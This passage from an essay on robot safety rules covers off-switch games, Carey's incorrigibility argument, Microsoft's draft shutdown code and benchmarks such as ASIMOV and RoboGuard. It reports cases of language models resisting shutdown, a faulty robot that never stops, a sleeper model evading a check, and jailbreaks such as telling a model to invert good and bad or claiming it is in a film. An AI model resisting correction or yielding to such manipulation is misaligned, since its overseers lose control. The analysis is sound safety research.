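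10(1 − *p* − *e*).

So the robot should wait only if the person's error rate is below 1 − *p*, the robot's own chance of being wrong. A robot that is 60% sure should defer to anyone who errs less than 40% of the time, while one that is 99% sure should defer only to someone who errs less than 1%.

A robot is sometimes right to ignore a person who tries to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so it would be irresponsible to show her an off switch. But a car that was wrongly 99% sure it was doing the right thing would ignore a competent adult by the same calculation.

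Their model of human error is kinder to the person than a fixed error rate. It makes mistakes rarer as the stakes rise. The probability that she allows an action worth *U* is

1 / (1 + e^(−*U*/*β*)),

where e is the usual mathematical constant and a larger *β* means more mistakes. With *β* = 10, she misjudges an action worth 10 or −10 about 27% of the time, but one worth 50 or −50 less than 1% of the time. Such a person would be an excellent safeguard against disasters. Real people don't always fit this pattern, since a toddler doesn't become a better judge of braking distances as the car goes faster.

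Later analyses reach similar conclusions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a fine balance between the robot's uncertainty and the person's rationality. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the robot estimates the person's preferences from what she communicates. The paper proves that with a fully rational person, the robot never disables the switch. With a person of limited rationality, it can leave the switch enabled only if it is uncertain. The 40% example shows that uncertainty alone isn't sufficient.

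### When inferring beats obeying

The off-switch game concerns one decision. Milli and colleagues studied a robot that receives a long series of orders and can learn from them. At each step a person orders an action, and the robot chooses whether to follow the order. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features,

*θ*₁*φ*₁ + *θ*₂*φ*₂ + …,

where the features *φ* might be how hot or how strong a drink is, and the weights *θ* are the person's preferences. She usually orders the action that is best by her own weights, but sometimes makes mistakes.

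"Should Robots be Obedient?" compares a robot that always follows the latest order with one that estimates the person's preferences from all her orders so far and takes the action that best satisfies them. If the person never makes a mistake, the ideal robot always obeys. If she does make mistakes, and the robot's model of her is correct, inferring her preferences does better on average than obeying her orders. In the long run, the inferring robot follows an order only when that order is the best one. Its advantage over the obedient robot is largest when the person makes many mistakes, though it then learns her preferences more slowly because her orders are less reliable evidence.

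The result reverses when the robot's model of its owner leaves something out. Suppose that over 100 mornings the owner orders coffee 90 times and tea 10 times. The robot's model allows only one fixed preference, so after a while it concludes that she likes coffee and serves it every day. The same record of orders could have two explanations. If the ten orders for tea were slips of the tongue, the inferring robot will be right every morning, while an obedient robot would be right on 90% of them. If she ordered tea because her stomach hurt, the obedient robot would be right every morning and the inferring robot would be wrong whenever she was ill.

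In simulations with ten actions and ten features, Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model lacked some features disobeyed too often, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to, but did better than one that always obeyed. They conclude that designers should prefer a model with too many features to one with too few.

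Some models of a person's preferences rule out an order altogether. For example, a medium coffee might have more coffee and more milk than a small, and a large might exceed the medium by the same amounts. If a robot scores each size by a weighted sum of coffee and milk, no set of weights makes the medium the single best choice, because the score rises with size, falls with size, or is the same for all three. The robot would treat every order for a medium as a mistake.

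Milli and colleagues suggest a test for such gaps. The robot obeys its first ten orders, whatever its model predicts. For each order, it checks whether the preferences it would infer from that order alone would have led it to the same action. If they often wouldn't, the model is probably missing something and the robot should go on obeying. In the simulations, this did better than plain inference when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't. The test would detect a gap if an owner kept ordering medium coffee, but not if she ordered tea when she was ill, because a liking for tea would explain that single order.

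The way the robot estimates preferences also affects when it obeys. The simplest method picks the weights that make the past orders most probable. A robot using it follows a person's first order whenever a robot using any other inference method would, and its choices don't change if the designers misjudge how often she errs. The theoretically ideal method, which averages over all possible weights, has neither property. Milli and colleagues recommend that robots eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers make them err on the side of obedience.

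### Carey's objection

The proofs about deference assume that the robot's model of the person is correct. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that this makes the proofs least useful when the programmers have made a mistake, which is when people most need an off switch.

In Carey's example, the person has preference A or preference B with equal probability, and the robot can take a safe action or a risky one. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign in the formula for the risky action:

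| | Preference A | Preference B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 1 | 1 |
| Risky action, true value | 2 | −50 |
| Risky action, value with the sign error | 2 | 54 |

A robot with the error takes the risky action whatever the person says, because 2 and 54 are both more than 1. The error coincides with preference B in 5% of cases, and the loss of 50 in those cases lowers her average result by 2.5. The other 95% can raise it by at most 1.9. The person therefore loses on average, however well she chooses her orders.

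Letting the person order a shutdown after the risky action starts but before the harm occurs doesn't help. The faulty robot compares shutting down, worth 0, with carrying on, which it scores at 2 or 54. It is uncertain about her preferences, as Russell's second principle recommends, but −50 isn't among the possibilities it considers, so no order from her can make it stop.

If engineers hard-wire the robot to obey the shutdown order, she can do much better. She first orders the safe action. A working robot obeys, and she gets 1. A faulty robot starts the risky action, she shuts it down, and she gets 0. Her average is 0.9. But if the faulty robot can reach its goal by a route where nobody can give the shutdown order, it will take that route.

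Engineers might try to remove this incentive by rewarding the robot for shutting down. A large fixed reward makes even a working robot shut down, so the person gets nothing. A more careful version gives the robot a reward exactly equal to what it would have expected to gain by carrying on. Carey shows that this works if avoiding the switch has a small disadvantage for the robot, and fails if avoiding it has a small benefit, such as letting the robot reuse the switch's parts.

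Safety researchers would say the faulty robot isn't corrigible. By the usual definition, a corrigible system cooperates with whatever "its creators regard as a corrective intervention", despite default incentives to resist. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes this definition from a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues.

One reply is that the robot could detect the fault, as in Milli and colleagues' test with the first ten orders. Carey answers with a robot whose software records a good action and a bad one under the same name. The person always orders the good one. The robot predicts her orders perfectly and passes the test, but then performs the bad action forever, so if the good action was shutting down, it will never shut down again.

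Another reply is to give the robot a broader range of possibilities, so that −50 is among them. This would fix the sign error, and it fits Milli and colleagues' advice to include too many features. But Carey points out that no robot can reason about every possible world and set of preferences. Its designers will have to use approximations, and they can't be sure that these contain no mistakes.

Carey proposes supplementing assistance games with a small shutdown module that can override the rest of the robot's software and is simple enough for engineers to verify. The robot should have no incentive to remove or ignore this module and a slight incentive to keep it, even if much of its other programming is wrong. Carey thinks this is quite feasible within an assistance game, though he doesn't construct an example. The proposal resembles the Simplex arrangement, in which a simple backup can take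 over from a controller that nobody fully understands.

His objection is sound, but it applies equally to a robot with a fixed objective, which would also carry on after a sign error. It is a good argument for an off switch that doesn't depend on the robot's estimate of anyone's preferences, but it doesn't justify making the robot certain of its objective, since that would remove its reason to defer even when the programmers had made no mistakes.

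### Self-preservation and shutdown

Asimov's Laws rank obedience above self-preservation, so a robot should never protect itself by refusing a shutdown order. The First Law is more likely to cause problems, because a robot must refuse the order if it expects somebody to come to harm while it is off. If any tiny risk counts, a home-care robot will always have grounds to refuse, since its owner might fall during the night.

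A robot should avoid staircases and thieves, since its owner wants to keep it intact. It is harder to say whether it should ever resist an authorised person who wants to switch it off. The best case for resisting is a nursing robot that is holding a patient when someone presses the off button. But designers can handle this without leaving the choice to the robot, by making the shutdown command lower the patient before the motors stop and by fitting brakes that hold the load if the power is cut. The definition of corrigibility in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* fits this approach, because it applies where people have already designed safe shutdown procedures.

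Some people, such as the toddler in the car, shouldn't be able to use the switch. Designers can stop them with a lock or a password, so the toddler isn't a good reason for resistance either.

Sometimes an authorised adult is mistaken and the robot is right. Under the off-switch calculation, a sufficiently confident robot should then carry on, but its confidence comes from the same model that may contain Carey's sign error. Wrongly resisting shutdown is usually worse than wrongly accepting it, because the owner may have no way to correct a robot that resists, whereas she can turn a compliant one back on and has usually lost only a cup of coffee. There will be exceptions, such as a robot that someone switches off just before its owner collapses, but a general permission to resist would be a poor way to prevent them.

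Microsoft's draft code takes the same position. Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) reports that the company's models must never resist correction or shutdown and must treat any breach of the code as a failure. These rules respond to fears that AI will go to dangerous lengths to finish a task. Gibson adds that users and operators can't override the code's red lines, and that any other AI systems a model delegates work to must also obey shutdown instructions. This last rule closes a gap that Carey identified, in which a robot shuts down obediently but leaves a helper running. The duty applies to shutdown by "authorised people", so the code depends on a reliable way to recognise them.

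The draft was open for public consultation for six weeks, and Microsoft plans to use a revised version to guide model development from 2027. A written rule does not guarantee that a model will follow it. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined an earlier case in which a language model had resisted shutdown in a software environment. It traced the resistance to a misguided attempt to finish what the model treated as its main task. The resistance disappeared when the researchers stated clearly that complying with shutdown came first. That result suggests a ranking problem much like Speedy's, with a simple remedy, but the remedy may not be enough for robots. In February 2026, Palisade Research's *Technical Report* found that a robot directed by a language model sometimes resisted shutdown, and that explicit instructions to allow shutdown made this rarer but did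 not eliminate it.

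## Rules in plain language: robots directed by language models

Palisade's researchers told their robot in ordinary English to allow shutdown. In 2009 that would have seemed a hopeless way to control a machine. Singer (2009), in *Isaac Asimov’s Laws of Robotics Are Wrong*, quotes the roboticist Daniel Wilson, who thought the Laws were neat but useless, partly because "they are in English" and he didn't see how anyone could program that. Rodney Brooks, whose company iRobot took its name from Asimov's book, said his robots didn't follow the Laws because he couldn't build them in.

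Earlier robot software could work with a distance or a force but not with the word "hurt". A large language model, a neural network trained on an enormous amount of text, can take rules written in English directly. An engineer gives it the rules, a description of the scene and a proposed action, and asks whether the action breaks any of the rules.

Suppose a home-care robot's only rule is the First Law, and its software proposes handing a cup of hot coffee to its owner's two-year-old grandson. The Law doesn't mention coffee, toddlers or temperature, but a good model will still reject the action because it learned from text in which hot drinks scald small children. The engineer never defined harm and has in effect borrowed a definition from the way millions of people use the word, with the drawback that nobody can look that definition up.

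A written rule also restricts a language model less strictly than a constraint restricts a planner. A planner excludes any action that breaks a constraint. The sentence "do not injure people" only makes some of the model's answers more likely, and another sentence in the same input can make them less likely again.

### AutoRT's constitution

Google DeepMind used written rules on real robots in *AutoRT* (2024). Robots learn new skills from recorded experience, which is much scarcer than text, and AutoRT was a way to collect more of it. A large model, the "orchestrator", used images from the robots' cameras to identify what they could do there and propose tasks for one or more of them.

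The model made up the tasks itself, so it could propose a dangerous one. To prevent this, the developers gave it a robot constitution, a list of plain-language rules, some based on Asimov's Laws and others about safety and the robot's own body. The model had to check its proposals against these rules. For example, if the camera showed a table with a sponge, a kettle and a sleeping cat, the model might propose wiping the table, lifting the kettle and moving the cat, and then drop any task that broke a rule.

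This check takes little effort, and anyone can read the rules. But a model that doesn't recognise that the kettle is hot when it proposes lifting it may well miss this again during the check. The developers also wrote the rules by hand, and as *SciFi-Benchmark* points out, a handwritten list covers few of the rare dangers that a robot might meet.

### The ASIMOV Benchmark

Researchers at Google DeepMind released the ASIMOV Benchmark in March 2025 to measure how well models judge such dangers and whether a constitution helps. They used text and image generators to turn images of real scenes and hospitals' injury reports into undesirable situations. A report of someone slipping on a wet floor could become a question about whether a robot should mop while its owner is cooking. People judged which actions were acceptable, and a model's score was the share of its answers that matched those judgments.

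The researchers also tested each constitution under attack, by telling the model to invert good and bad. These are the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro:

| Constitution | Normal | Told to invert good and bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Best generated constitution | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

In normal use, the Three Laws raised the model's score by only 1.5 percentage points. The model had evidently learned most of what people think about dangerous actions before it was given any rules. Under attack, the Laws made much more difference and nearly doubled the score. Without a constitution, the model scored 33.6% under attack. It would have scored 16.4% if it had inverted all its answers, so it was mostly doing what the attacker asked.

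Some of the improvement may have come from the question rather than the rules. A model with a constitution can be asked whether an action breaks it, but a model without one has to be asked whether the action is desirable. An instruction to swap good and bad interferes directly with the second question but less with the first, because an action can break a rule whether breaking it is good or bad. To separate the two effects, the researchers would need to give the model an irrelevant constitution and ask whether the action breaks it.

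The best constitution came from a language model, which derived rules from the dangerous situations. The researchers could then improve a constitution by automatic amendment, in which the model generates cases where a rule would give the wrong result and rewrites the rule to allow for them. But amendment lowered the average score of the Three Laws. Perhaps the Laws are so general that the model was already making sensible exceptions to them, and writing some down led it to miss others.

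More specific rules cause other problems. In one case, a rule protected fragile items, and the model forbade the robot to cut a banana, which bruises easily and is damaged by cutting. Weld and Etzioni's softbot would have made the same mistake if bananas had been on its list of protected objects. Unlike the softbot, the language model could probably have explained why people cut bananas, but it applied the rule's wording without accounting for its purpose. An exception for food would fix this case, but the rule would then no longer protect a wedding cake that the robot was asked to carry.

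All these scores measure judgement, not action. A model can give the right answer about mopping and still send a robot across a wet floor, either because its planning doesn't include that question or because it doesn't detect that the floor is wet.

### Rules from science fiction

*SciFi-Benchmark*, by some of the same researchers, applied the method to stories. A language model recalled moments from 824 works, including films, novels and 95 scientific books, in which a machine made an important decision. The model then suggested alternative actions, and people marked which were acceptable. The machines' original decisions were acceptable only 21.2% of the time. A current model's choices agreed with people's 79.4% of the time, or 95.8% when it was given a generated constitution.

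The comparison with fiction doesn't mean much, because stories tend to need machines that misbehave. The 95.8% figure is more useful, though it is based on 264 answers to 51 questions, and the researchers kept only answers on which people agreed. The model's descriptions of fiction were also unreliable. It described Skynet, the military computer in *The Terminator*, as wanting to preserve life on Earth, but in the film Skynet acts to protect itself.

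Rules derived from stories can repeat the conflicts in those stories. One rule, based on Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, forbids a robot to start violence against humans "unless in immediate self-defense". That exception puts Asimov's Third Law above his First. While assembling one constitution of 128 rules, the researchers' software rejected 579 candidates that it flagged for ethical problems.

### When the wording hardly matters

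A more recent experiment suggests that the exact text of a constitution may matter less than having one. Kolář (2026), in *Emergent Alignment*, worked with a small language model and no robot. Training a model to cheat on programming tasks can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Kolář tried to prevent this by adding what he calls a "conscience" step, in which a frozen copy of the model checks each answer against a version of the Three Laws. When an answer fails, the model produces an ethical alternative, and the pair becomes a lesson in what to prefer. The training then minimises

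*L* = *L*(task) + 0.1 × *L*(preference),

where the first term measures how badly the model does its task and the second how badly it follows those lessons.

A larger model graded the results out of 100. The model with the conscience step scored 91, compared with 85 with no such protection and 87 for Constitutional AI, an established method that also has a model criticise its own answers using written principles. Kolář then replaced the Three Laws with other tests, which made a negligible difference. One added the Zeroth Law, another was based on what Jesus would do, and a third on what a reasonable, law-abiding person would do.

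The Laws seem to have worked here mainly as a reminder, since any of these questions prompts the model to apply what it has already learned about right and wrong. But only six points separated the best method from no method, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of the wording. In the ASIMOV Benchmark, the best generated constitution beat the Three Laws by nearly 16 points when the model was under attack and by less than 3 otherwise, so wording may matter most when somebody is trying to persuade the model to ignore the rules.

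The conscience step also failed to detect a "sleeper" model, which behaves well until a particular trigger appears. It detected the bad behaviour only after the trigger appeared.

### Seeing the danger and knowing the robot's limits

Gemini 1.5 Pro is now several generations old, and Google DeepMind has also replaced the benchmark. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which tests whether a model can judge the effects of actions, follow events on video and respect a particular robot's limits. The paper tests the leading models of September 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1.

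The first part has 319 written scenarios based on reports in a US database of emergency-room visits. In one, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model has to pick the most likely injury and its severity. It must then predict how an action, such as telling the grandmother, would change the risk and how severe the most likely injury would be afterwards.

| Question | Accuracy |
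|---|---|
| What injury is likeliest? | 92.3% (average of the three models) |
| Is it severe? | 88.7% (average of the three models) |
| How does the action change the risk? | 74% (top models) |
| How severe is the likeliest injury after the action? | 66% (top models) |

The last two questions matter most for the First Law's inaction clause, and the models did worst on them. The scores probably overstate how well the models would do on a robot, because Jindal and colleagues discarded scenarios on which their five human raters disagreed, and a robot has to handle ambiguous situations too.

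The second part consists of 287 short generated videos. GPT-5's accuracy in recognising risks was 40% lower on video than on text, and Claude Opus 4.1's was 27% lower. The drop was smaller for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models also had to find the last moment when a robot could still have prevented the injury. Gemini's answer was off by 0.75 seconds on average, and was within half a second of the human raters' answer in 56% of the videos.

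A robot that steps in half a second too early is a nuisance, but one that steps in half a second after the last possible moment fails to prevent the injury. A designer could have the robot act a second before the model's estimate of that moment, which would prevent more injuries but produce more needless rescues. Asimov's robots also erred toward needless rescue when they dragged men out of harmless radiation.

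In the third part, the model gets a picture and a rule about the robot's body, and has to point to the objects the robot may handle. One rule allows 10 kg per arm, requires both arms for anything from 10 to 20 kg, and forbids anything heavier. Under another, the gripper is a simple clamp and can't lift objects that would swing round because their weight is off-centre. The models all broke such rules, in 38.6% to 75% of cases. The type and shape of the gripper caused the most trouble. People rarely write about what a clamp can hold, so a model can't learn this from ordinary English as it can learn that hot coffee scalds.

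In one failure, the model knew the relevant facts but still answered wrongly. The rule forbade touching anything hot from friction, and the picture showed a climbing rope that was glowing and smoking. The model correctly identified the hot section but then pointed to it, having somehow turned a request for objects that met the rule into a request for objects that broke it. An auditor who read only the first half of its reasoning would have missed the error.

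Jindal and colleagues reduced these errors by training a model to list every object, mark each one as allowed or forbidden, and then point only to those it marked as allowed. With just 200 training examples, this model broke fewer rules than any of the others, and its reasoning was half as long. The procedure resembles that of the softbot's planner, which compared each effect with each constraint, but here a language model makes the comparisons and can get them wrong.

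A model breaks a rule only by pointing to a forbidden object, so one that pointed to nothing would have a perfect record. Dont-disturb constraints have the same loophole. Jindal and colleagues therefore checked that the extra training hadn't made their model significantly worse at pointing.

### Robots in 2026

On July 30, 2026, Google DeepMind released a new set of models for robots. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes how they divide the work. Gemini Robotics ER 2, the reasoning model, takes instructions, observes the room and plans the steps. A second model turns each step into movements. Asked to put a watering can into a green bin on the bottom shelf, a humanoid robot walks to the table, picks up the can and carries it to the bin. Plain-language safety rules mainly concern the reasoning model, whose decisions the second model has to carry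 out.

The release also included ASIMOV-Agentic, another successor to the benchmark, which tests this arrangement. It measures whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe requests to use its tools, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. These tasks are closer to the decisions a working robot makes than answering a yes-or-no question about a picture.

Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that the new model outperformed its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. It stopped a humanoid robot when someone came close and resumed work only when the area was clear. A distance sensor and an if-then rule could produce much the same behaviour, and it would be easier to prove that they always worked. The language model is more useful where no sensor measures the danger,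 such as when a child has a pill in his mouth.

Timing is still a weakness. The model identified the moment of a key event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. If the coffee flows at 40 millilitres a second, stopping that late pours an extra 38 millilitres. When the model had to place each frame of a video in one of five stages of a task, it was right 57.4% of the time, better than competing models.

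Google DeepMind's official description of its model, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), requires users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work, including healthcare and transport. This seems to rule out using it to direct a home-care robot when the owner is lying on the floor.

Other researchers doubt that good test results are enough. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots at work, treats ASIMOV-Agentic as necessary but insufficient, because it evaluates a model under test conditions but doesn't certify the whole robot or establish what that robot may do at a particular site. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of robot safety, adds that robots doing specialised work need knowledge of their field as well as general common sense. For example, a robot with enough common sense not to hand coffee to a toddler may still have very little knowledge of high-voltage equipment.

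Recognising a danger also doesn't mean a robot will refuse to cause it. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviews several tests in simulated homes. In one from 2024, with 450 hazardous tasks, the robots' models refused only 5–10% of dangerous instructions. Another, from 2025, had 8,100 hazardous instructions arranged by Asimov's Three Laws, and even models that perceived the scene well refused almost none of them. In a third, prompting the model to reason about safety made it safer but left more tasks unfinished. The models in these tests are old, so the rates may be much better now. But the smoking rope showed the same gap between what a model can identify and what it does, and a benchmark made up only of questions can't detect that gap.

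Cui, Zhao and colleagues similarly argue in *EmbodiSafety* (November 2026) that tests of rule-following and yes-or-no judgements don't show whether a model understands the hazards around it. Their benchmark has 1,092 tasks based on a single moment and 540 that follow events over a longer period. The longer tasks matter because some dangers aren't visible in any one picture. For example, a pan on a lit stove becomes dangerous only when the robot leaves the kitchen.

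### Turning English into checks

Engineers can also use a language model to interpret the rules and something more predictable to enforce them. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) introduced one such system, RoboGuard, an ethical governor whose rules are first written in English.

RoboGuard has two parts. The first is a language model, separate from the one that plans the robot's actions. It applies the written rules to the robot's surroundings and expresses the result in linear temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. The second is conventional software that checks the robot's plan against these formulas and looks for a sequence of actions that satisfies them.

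Suppose one rule is that the robot must not block emergency exits, and its map shows that door 3 is an exit. The language model might produce

always (not parked at door 3).

This formula has to hold at every step of the plan. A rule about knocking before entering the bedroom needs a different form:

(not in the bedroom) until (has knocked).

One plan is to go to the door, knock and enter, and another is to go to the door, enter and knock. Both contain the same three actions, so a filter that checked each action separately would treat them alike. The formula permits only the first plan, because in the second the robot is in the bedroom before it has knocked. The formula can also use "eventually" for tasks the robot must not leave undone. For example, it can require a robot that has turned on the stove to eventually turn it off, which also covers the case of the forgotten pan.

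The separation is meant to protect the robot from people who try to manipulate it with words. An attacker might get the planning model to block an exit by telling it that it is acting in a film and that parking there is part of the scene. The checking software receives the plan, which ends at door 3, and a formula that forbids this, but it doesn't process the conversation. The researchers call RoboGuard's first part a "root-of-trust" model because the rest of the system relies on it. They tested RoboGuard against RoboPAIR, an automated method of tricking robots.

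RoboGuard uses the language model's judgement at an earlier stage than AutoRT does. AutoRT's model decides about each proposed task in a way that nobody can inspect. RoboGuard's model writes down an interpretation of the rules, which a person could examine before the robot moves, and the checking after that is exact. But exact checking doesn't help if the model has translated the rules badly. A formula can't cover door 3 if the map doesn't mark it as an exit, or a frightened child if the robot's vocabulary has no term for one. Such details can matter a great deal, as they did for Waldner and colleagues' simulated arm.

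*RoboSafe* (2025) uses short computer programs instead of fixed formulas, and writes new ones as the robot works. Before each action, a model that handles both images and text reviews the robot's recent actions for anything that has become dangerous with time, such as a tap left running. It also uses the camera image and a memory of similar cases to assess whether the next action is safe in the current scene. The model turns both assessments into conditions that a Python program can test. The system blocks the next action if it is dangerous, and makes the robot plan again if it has neglected something.

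RoboSafe's programs cope better with situations that nobody listed in advance, but the language model is again involved in every decision, and there is no finished set of rules for a regulator to approve. RoboGuard's formulas are easier to audit, so I would want them for an emergency exit, though I would want RoboSafe's adaptability in a kitchen.

### Rules or judgement

Companies that make general-purpose language models have also had to choose between rules and judgement. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, mostly favours judgement. According to the document, rules are more predictable and harder to argue a model out of, but they can't anticipate every case and can do harm when followed rigidly. It therefore consists mostly of values and the reasons for them, with a short list of absolute prohibitions for the most dangerous cases, such as helping to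 make biological weapons.

It also ranks the model's priorities, with safety above ethics in general and both above helpfulness. Unlike Asimov's ranking, this one is deliberately not strict. Higher priorities should usually prevail, but the model is supposed to weigh them all rather than use the lower ones only to break ties. This avoids Bostrom's problem of the robot that never makes the tea. The absolute prohibitions work like constraints, and the rest works like a cost function with unspecified weights.

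A robot built on these principles would almost certainly cut the banana. It would be harder to audit than a robot with ranked rules, because it keeps no numerical record of how it weighs competing considerations. That trade-off seems reasonable for a chatbot, but less so for a machine with a 10 kg payload, where a regulator may want to know in advance exactly what it won't do.

In September 2026, during a public argument over whether AI might destroy humanity, the technology investor Tyler Winklevoss argued in a post that nobody needs the government to explain how to make AI safe, because Asimov had answered these questions in the 1940s. He wrote that the leading companies "can hardcode Asimov's Laws of Robotics into their models today" (Novak, 2026, *Noted Brain Genius Tyler Winklevoss Thinks Isaac Asimov Already Solved the AI Apocalypse*).

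Anyone can put the Three Laws into a model's instructions in a few seconds, and the ASIMOV Benchmark suggests that this improves the model's answers slightly in normal use and more under attack. But this isn't hard-coding, because a language model has no line of code where a law could go. Novak compares the proposal to telling a chatbot to "make no mistakes". Even with the Three Laws in its instructions, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the wrong answer about 15% of the time.

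Novak's main objection is to the word "harm". An AI system that emptied every account at a bank would injure nobody physically, at least at first, so a narrow reading of the First Law would allow it. The broadest reading might forbid ordinary business, since high interest rates and rising rents hurt people too. He also points out that "Runaround" is about how hard the Laws are to follow. Nautilus' *Isaac Asimov Showed Us How to Avoid the AI Apocalypse* (2026) makes the same point about Asimov's fiction as a whole, and adds that in the late novels robots seem to do the worst harm when they follow the Laws most closely.

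The objection about harm is weaker than it looks, because a current language model would easily recognise that emptying people's bank accounts harms them. It doesn't need a definition of harm, just as it doesn't need one of scalding. The other two Laws seem to me to fit worse. The Second would require a model to obey anyone whose order didn't harm a person, and Singer asked in 2009 whether he wanted Osama bin Laden to be able to command his robot. The Third would require a model to preserve itself unless ordered otherwise, but Microsoft's draft code forbids its models from ever resisting shutdown.

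Some customers don't want the First Law either. Novak recalls that Anthropic tried to stop the US military from using its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that the Defense Secretary blacklisted the company when it refused to back down. Singer thought the most important reason nobody had applied the Laws was that armed forces paid for much of the research on robots and wanted weapons such as missile-carrying drones, which are built to harm people.

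## Can any fixed set of rules be enough?

A customer who wanted the First Law, and had a robot that applied it exactly as written, would still face a more general doubt. Lawyers and philosophers have long questioned whether any fixed list of rules can be right in every case. For robots, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A robot can meet an unlimited variety of situations.
2. Any finite set of rules gives the wrong answer in some of them.
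3. Recognising those cases takes judgement that the rules don't supply.

So no fixed set of rules is enough.

### Toy cars and exploding goldfinches

In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his 1961 book *The Concept of Law*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained why lawmakers can't plan for everything. If the world had a limited number of features, and lawmakers knew all the ways these could combine, they could settle every case in advance. But lawmakers are "men, not gods". They don't know what will happen and haven't decided what they want in cases they have never imagined.

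Suppose a town council bans vehicles from its park. It has chosen peace and quiet over cars, buses and motorcycles. Then a child arrives with an electric toy car. The council never decided whether quiet matters more than the child's fun, so nobody can find the answer by reading the rule more carefully, and somebody has to make a new choice.

Hart called this feature of rules "open texture", a term from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, distinguishes it from vagueness. A rule that requires a "reasonable" speed is vague from the start, whereas open texture is the risk that even a precise word will become vague when something unexpected happens. Schauer borrows an example from J. L. Austin, in which a bird passes every test for being a goldfinch and then explodes. People wouldn't know what to call it. A robot's software would still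 return an answer, but perhaps not one anybody would have chosen.

Rules can also go wrong when their words are clear. In 1958 Lon Fuller, arguing with Hart, imagined a railway station that bans sleeping to keep people from living there. A passenger who nods off while waiting for a late train clearly breaks the rule, though there is no reason to object to him.

Clarke finds many such failures in Asimov's fiction. In one story, a man orders a robot to pull a bar "firmly". The robot is far stronger than he is, so it bends the bar and ruins the controls of an important experiment. In another, household robots clear away the evidence of a murder because nobody thought to order them to leave it. Clarke adds his own example, in which an intruder disables a robot guard by telling it to do nothing until he calls.

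Clarke tried to fill the gaps with extra laws. One required a robot to do the job it was programmed for, and another barred it from helping to build robots that weren't subject to the Laws. The longer list was more complicated and still didn't guarantee good behaviour. He concluded that Asimov's stories, taken together, disprove their original premise that a set of rules can reliably control robots.

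The stories can't support that conclusion. One imaginable counterexample shows that the Three Laws are unreliable, but not that every other set of rules would be. Asimov also had a reason to keep the Laws imperfect. He was pleased that their 61 words contained "just enough ambiguity" to supply him with plots.

### Can anyone write morality down?

In *Virtue and Reason*, John McDowell (1979) makes the general claim that Clarke needs. He argues that however subtle a moral code was, cases would turn up in which applying it mechanically would seem wrong to the person who wrote it. This could happen without her changing her mind, because her moral outlook never fitted a formula. A kind person usually avoids upsetting people, but will upset one person when another has a right that matters more. McDowell thinks she recognises such cases by a trained sensitivity, which he compares to perception.

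Jonathan Dancy goes further, holding that a fact can be a reason for an action in one case and a reason against it in another, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016). A remark's humor is often a reason to make it, but in some company it may be a reason to keep quiet. If Dancy is right, a cost function that gives each feature a fixed weight will make mistakes. For example, speed is good when a home-care robot is fetching a blanket but bad when it is helping its owner out of the bath.

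An engineer could give speed a different weight at bath time. Similarly, philosophers who defend moral principles accept that context can change the force of a reason, but think the changes may follow a pattern that somebody could write down. For example, on one reading, Kant held that someone's happiness counts in favour of an action if the action is consistent with the moral law, and otherwise counts for nothing. Dancy replies that if reasons work as he thinks, any principles that fitted them would be "cosmic accidents". That might trouble a philosopher looking for the foundations of morality, but an engineer could use an accidental pattern as long as it held.

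The case against fixed rules for robots doesn't need Dancy's strong view. Chappell (2005), reviewing Dancy's *Ethics without Principles*, points out that the book's position must amount to more than the platitude that people shouldn't make moral decisions "algorithmically". Even defenders of principles can agree that applying them takes judgement. A robot's software must compute that judgement, along with every other step, without outside help.

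More rules don't obviously provide that judgement. Hart observes that rules for interpreting rules also use general terms that need interpreting. The philosopher Richard Holton suggests adding a "that's it" clause to each principle, meaning that no other principle overrides it. For example, an act is wrong if it is a lie and "that's it". A robot could apply this clause only if it could tell that nothing else about the situation mattered, which was the original difficulty.

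McDowell also uses an example from Wittgenstein in which someone told to keep adding 2 writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000, then continues with 1004 and 1008. His answers up to 1000 were all correct, so no finite run of correct answers could have ruled out the later ones. Engineers have the same problem when they test a trained network, because they can't read it the way they could read a line of code that adds 2.

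Yet trained networks also weaken the argument. Once trained, a network is a fixed procedure, but it can make exceptions that nobody wrote down, as a language model does when it refuses to hand hot coffee to a toddler. In *Towards the Ethical Robot* (1991), James Gips noticed that neural networks fit Aristotle's idea that people become good through practice rather than by learning a theory. If networks can acquire good judgement, the argument holds only for rules that people write down, not for every fixed policy. However, nobody can read a trained network's policy to find out what exceptions it will make.

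### A warehouse and a home

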